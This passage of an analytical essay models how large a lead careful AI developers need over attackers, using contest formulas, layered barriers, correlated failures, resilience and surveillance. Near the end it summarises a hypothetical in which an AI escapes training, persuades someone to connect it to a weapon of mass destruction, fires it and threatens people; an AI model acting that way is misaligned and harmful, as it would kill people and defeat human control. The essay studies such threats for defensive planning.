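At a four-month doubling time, the same limit can therefore require a lead of eight months or five and a half years. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit wars fought in nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit better where the losing side can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. The difference form also gives a side that makes no effort some chance of success.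 That makes sense for a country that surrenders and keeps part of its wealth, but not for someone who has never tried to make a pathogen.

Defenders could have good data on attacks that often succeed and still not know how large a lead would make success extremely rare, because both forms can fit the same data. Suppose attackers succeed one time in ten when the defender puts in about twice their effort. The ratio form with m = 3 fits that rate, and so does the difference form with k at about 0.02. But to reduce p to 1 in 100,000, the defender needs a 46-fold lead under the ratio form and a 6.7-fold lead under the difference form.

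The choice of formula may not matter if each attempt has a minimum chance of success that the defender can't reduce. If that minimum is 1 in 20,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at least about 5 percent with any lead.

Mistakes about the defense can have a similar effect. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Bostrom uses the test to show that a careful calculation can contain a hidden flaw. If defenders calculate a total risk of 1 percent, there may still be a chance that they have misjudged their defense so badly that a determined attacker would get through. If that chance is also 1 percent, the total risk doubles to about 2 percent. A longer lead removes this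 added risk only if the defenders use the extra time to find the mistake.

### Attacks that must pass several barriers

An attempt usually has to get through several steps. The Firefox attacks, for example, chained more than one flaw. If an attacker has to pass six independent barriers and each stops 85 percent of attempts, the chance of passing them all is 0.15^6, or about 1 in 88,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1.1 percent, which is close to the target even though no single barrier is very good.

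Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied this kind of layered defense against large numbers of AI attackers. If q is the chance of passing one barrier and b is the number of barriers, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q^b)^n

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) found that a few more barriers, or slightly better ones, can offset an exponential increase in attempts. Ten barriers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the chance that any of five attempts succeeds near 1 in 1,000. Keeping it there against five million attempts would take only 16 or 17 more barriers of the same quality. If the careful side's AI makes each of the six barriers in the earlier example stop 90 percent of attempts instead of 85, the chance that an attempt passes all six falls to one in a million.

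Barriers don't have to stop an attacker if they cause enough delay for someone to notice. In Lohn's model of delay, the chance of passing b barriers unnoticed is e^(−s × b), where s is the rate at which defenders detect attackers multiplied by the time it takes to pass each barrier. An s of 1 means the average detection takes as long as passing one barrier. To reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000, a defender with one barrier needs an s of 11.5, while a defender with 12 barriers needs slightly less than 1. So with enough barriers, defenders may not need to be faster than attackers.

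Defenders do need to avoid falling behind. With 12 barriers, halving s from 1 to 0.5 raises the attacker's chance about 400-fold, to 1 in 400. If both sides speed up equally, s doesn't change, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time.

### Shared weaknesses and attackers who learn

As with the layers of a hardened network, this arithmetic assumes that barriers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always fail in the same situations. Dung and Mai were writing about methods for making AI systems safe, not barriers against attackers. They compared seven such methods and tentatively concluded that many of the methods' weaknesses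 overlap.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a weakness that all six barriers share, such as an administrator's password. The total risk over 1,000 attempts rises from 1.1 percent to about 64 percent. Adding a seventh barrier that stops 85 percent of attempts but accepts the same password hardly helps, while adding one that stops only half of all attempts but has nothing in common with the others cuts the total to about 40 percent. Dung and Mai accordingly recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail for different reasons over more reliable ones that fail together.

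Attempts may not be independent either, which can help the defender. Today's worms and botnets send out many copies of one attack, and against a given target the copies typically all fail or all succeed, so a thousand copies are hardly more dangerous than one. Lohn worries that AI agents could make every attempt different.

Attackers could also learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker who has passed a barrier can get past it every time afterwards. Six barriers that each stop 85 percent of attempts then fall after an average of 34 failed tries, while an attacker who has to start again each time needs an average of about 88,000 attempts. The defender then has to catch the attacker during those failed tries. If defenders notice 5 percent of them, the attacker has a 22 percent chance of getting past all six barriers unnoticed. If they notice half, the chance is about 1 in 3,000.

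Lohn gives a larger example, with 100,000 attackers and 15 barriers. Each barrier takes an average of about 20 tries to break, and defenders notice 5 percent of tries. Lohn puts the chance that anyone succeeds at less than 5 percent, but this assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of tries. In the distribution from which Lohn takes that average, the number varies. Some attackers therefore get through quickly, and the chance that at least one of the 100,000 succeeds is about 99 percent. Bringing that chance below 5 percent takes 22 barriers instead of 15. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because each extra barrier roughly halves an attacker's chance of success.

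The model also assumes that defenders who catch an attacker can find and repair every barrier the attacker broke, and that attackers don't share what they learn. Perhaps more importantly, it assumes that defenders can see failed attempts. A hospital can log every failed login, but failed experiments on a pathogen in a private laboratory may go unseen.

### When people can recover

Many catastrophes are reversible, at least for humanity as a whole. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish between preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive a global one. An engineered virus would have to get past all three defenses to cause extinction. Some people live cut off from the outside world for months at a time or have several years of stored food, and a few survivors might be able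 to rebuild.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that somebody starts a catastrophe this century, a 20 percent chance that it then becomes global, and a 5 percent chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. The chance of extinction is the product, 0.1 percent. Halving any of the three halves the result, so it makes sense to work on whichever is easiest to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

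Resilience can greatly reduce the required lead if the goal is only to avoid extinction. If one successful attack in 20 leads to extinction, defenders can keep the risk of extinction to 1 percent over 1,000 attempts with a p of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. In the ratio form, this shortens the required lead by 17 months if m = 1 and by about 6 months if m = 3.

But a pandemic that killed a billion people would be a failure of containment even if everyone else recovered. Bostrom also sets his threshold for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade.

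A survivable attack can also change the odds of the next one. It might weaken the governments and hospitals needed to stop another, or frighten people into building defenses they had put off. Evidence about how people recover from natural disasters may not apply to a hostile AI, because an AI that is still running might search for survivors, which a virus doesn't do.

### Reducing the number of attempts

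Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe would reduce the risk from black-ball technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so devastating civilization could take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would make a difference in only about 7.5 percent of cases.

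The formula for repeated attempts can give a much more encouraging answer. If p is 1 in 100,000, going from 1,000 attempts to 500 halves the total risk, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If p is 1 in 100, the same change cuts it only from 99.996 percent to 99.3 percent. Bostrom is thinking of attackers who nearly always succeed once they have the technology. When a good defense already stops most attackers, removing some of them cuts the total risk by a much larger proportion.

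Bostrom suggests several targeted measures, including background checks for staff at some biological laboratories and closer tracking of key materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. He expects such measures to cover only some of the possible threats, and perhaps only temporarily.

He thinks general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

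Such a system would make the required lead much shorter. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, p would have to be about 1 in 800,000 to keep the total risk to 1 percent. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of the plots before they began, eight would remain, and p could be as high as 1 in 800. In the ratio form, this shortens the required lead by 40 months with m = 1 and by 13 months with m = 3.

The surveillance could itself lead to disaster. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect a dictator from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get another chance to replace it. He does not judge whether, overall, the protection is worth these dangers. Waiting to decide is also risky, because the system would take years to build and a new threat might emerge with only days of warning. One compromise is to build the system but leave most of it switched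 off, though a future government could still switch it on.

### Small risks over a long time

A constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. To keep the total low forever, the yearly risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 0.1 percent and halves every ten years, the total for all future years is about 1.5 percent.

The risk from a single published model falls over time because the careful side's lead over it keeps growing. In the ratio form with m = 1, p roughly halves each time the careful side doubles its effort. If that effort doubles every four months, attackers make the same number of attempts every month, and the risk in the first four months is 1 percent, then the total risk from that model is about 2 percent, however long people keep using it.

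If reckless developers keep publishing better models, the careful side's lead may stay fixed at eight times. In the ratio form, p then stays constant, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. In the difference form, a constant ratio is enough, because the gap widens as both sides grow. A defender with 388 units of effort against 100 holds p to 1 in 100,000. If both sides double, to 776 against 200, the gap doubles too and p falls to 1 in 10 billion.

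The claim that no fixed lead can be enough follows from only one of the two formulas. Whether it holds depends on how the balance changes as both sides put in more effort, which is the question Garfinkel and Dafoe asked. If more effort on both sides eventually favors defense, as in the finite-flaws model, the careful side mainly has to survive until then. If it doesn't, a constant lead only postpones the catastrophe, and the careful side has to pull further ahead, reduce the number of attempts or remove the means of attack.

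### The attacker chooses the domain

Attackers don't have to use the method that defenders have prepared for. Applied to leads, the "single domain theorem" from *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* gives this rule:

overall required lead = the largest required lead in any domain left open

Suppose attackers could cause a catastrophe in any of three domains, and containing them takes a lead of 5 months in software, 14 months in persuasion and 30 months in biology. A careful developer that is 20 months ahead could contain attacks in the first two domains but not an attack with a pathogen. Even a 29-month lead would not be enough. Suppose a government instead installed air filters and stockpiled masks, which takes one to five years. If that cut the requirement in biology to 10 months, the overall requirement would fall to the 14 months set by persuasion, and the developer's existing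 lead would be enough.

The rule describes the worst case. A criminal who knows how to break into networks can't necessarily switch to growing viruses, and attackers may misjudge which defense is weakest. AI probably makes switching easier, since the same model can help with both.

An attack can also pass through several domains without having to beat the defenses in each. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a hypothetical sequence in which an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon and threatens to fire again unless people obey. Strong defenses against hacking might not help, because a person lets the AI in. The essay leaves open how capable an AI would have to be for this to work.

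Taking the largest requirement is correct only if the careful side can apply its whole lead in every domain at once. A better model can help both network defenders and vaccine developers, but a chip can't do both jobs at the same time. Suppose defending each of three domains takes eight times the attacker's total effort, and the attacker can put everything into any one of them. The careful side has to prepare for all three, so it needs 24 times the attacker's effort. At a four-month doubling time, that is a lead of about 18 months instead of 12.

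The domain that requires the largest lead may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Defenders can't work out how far ahead they need to be against a weapon that doesn't exist yet, though a lead might let the careful side discover it first. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it.
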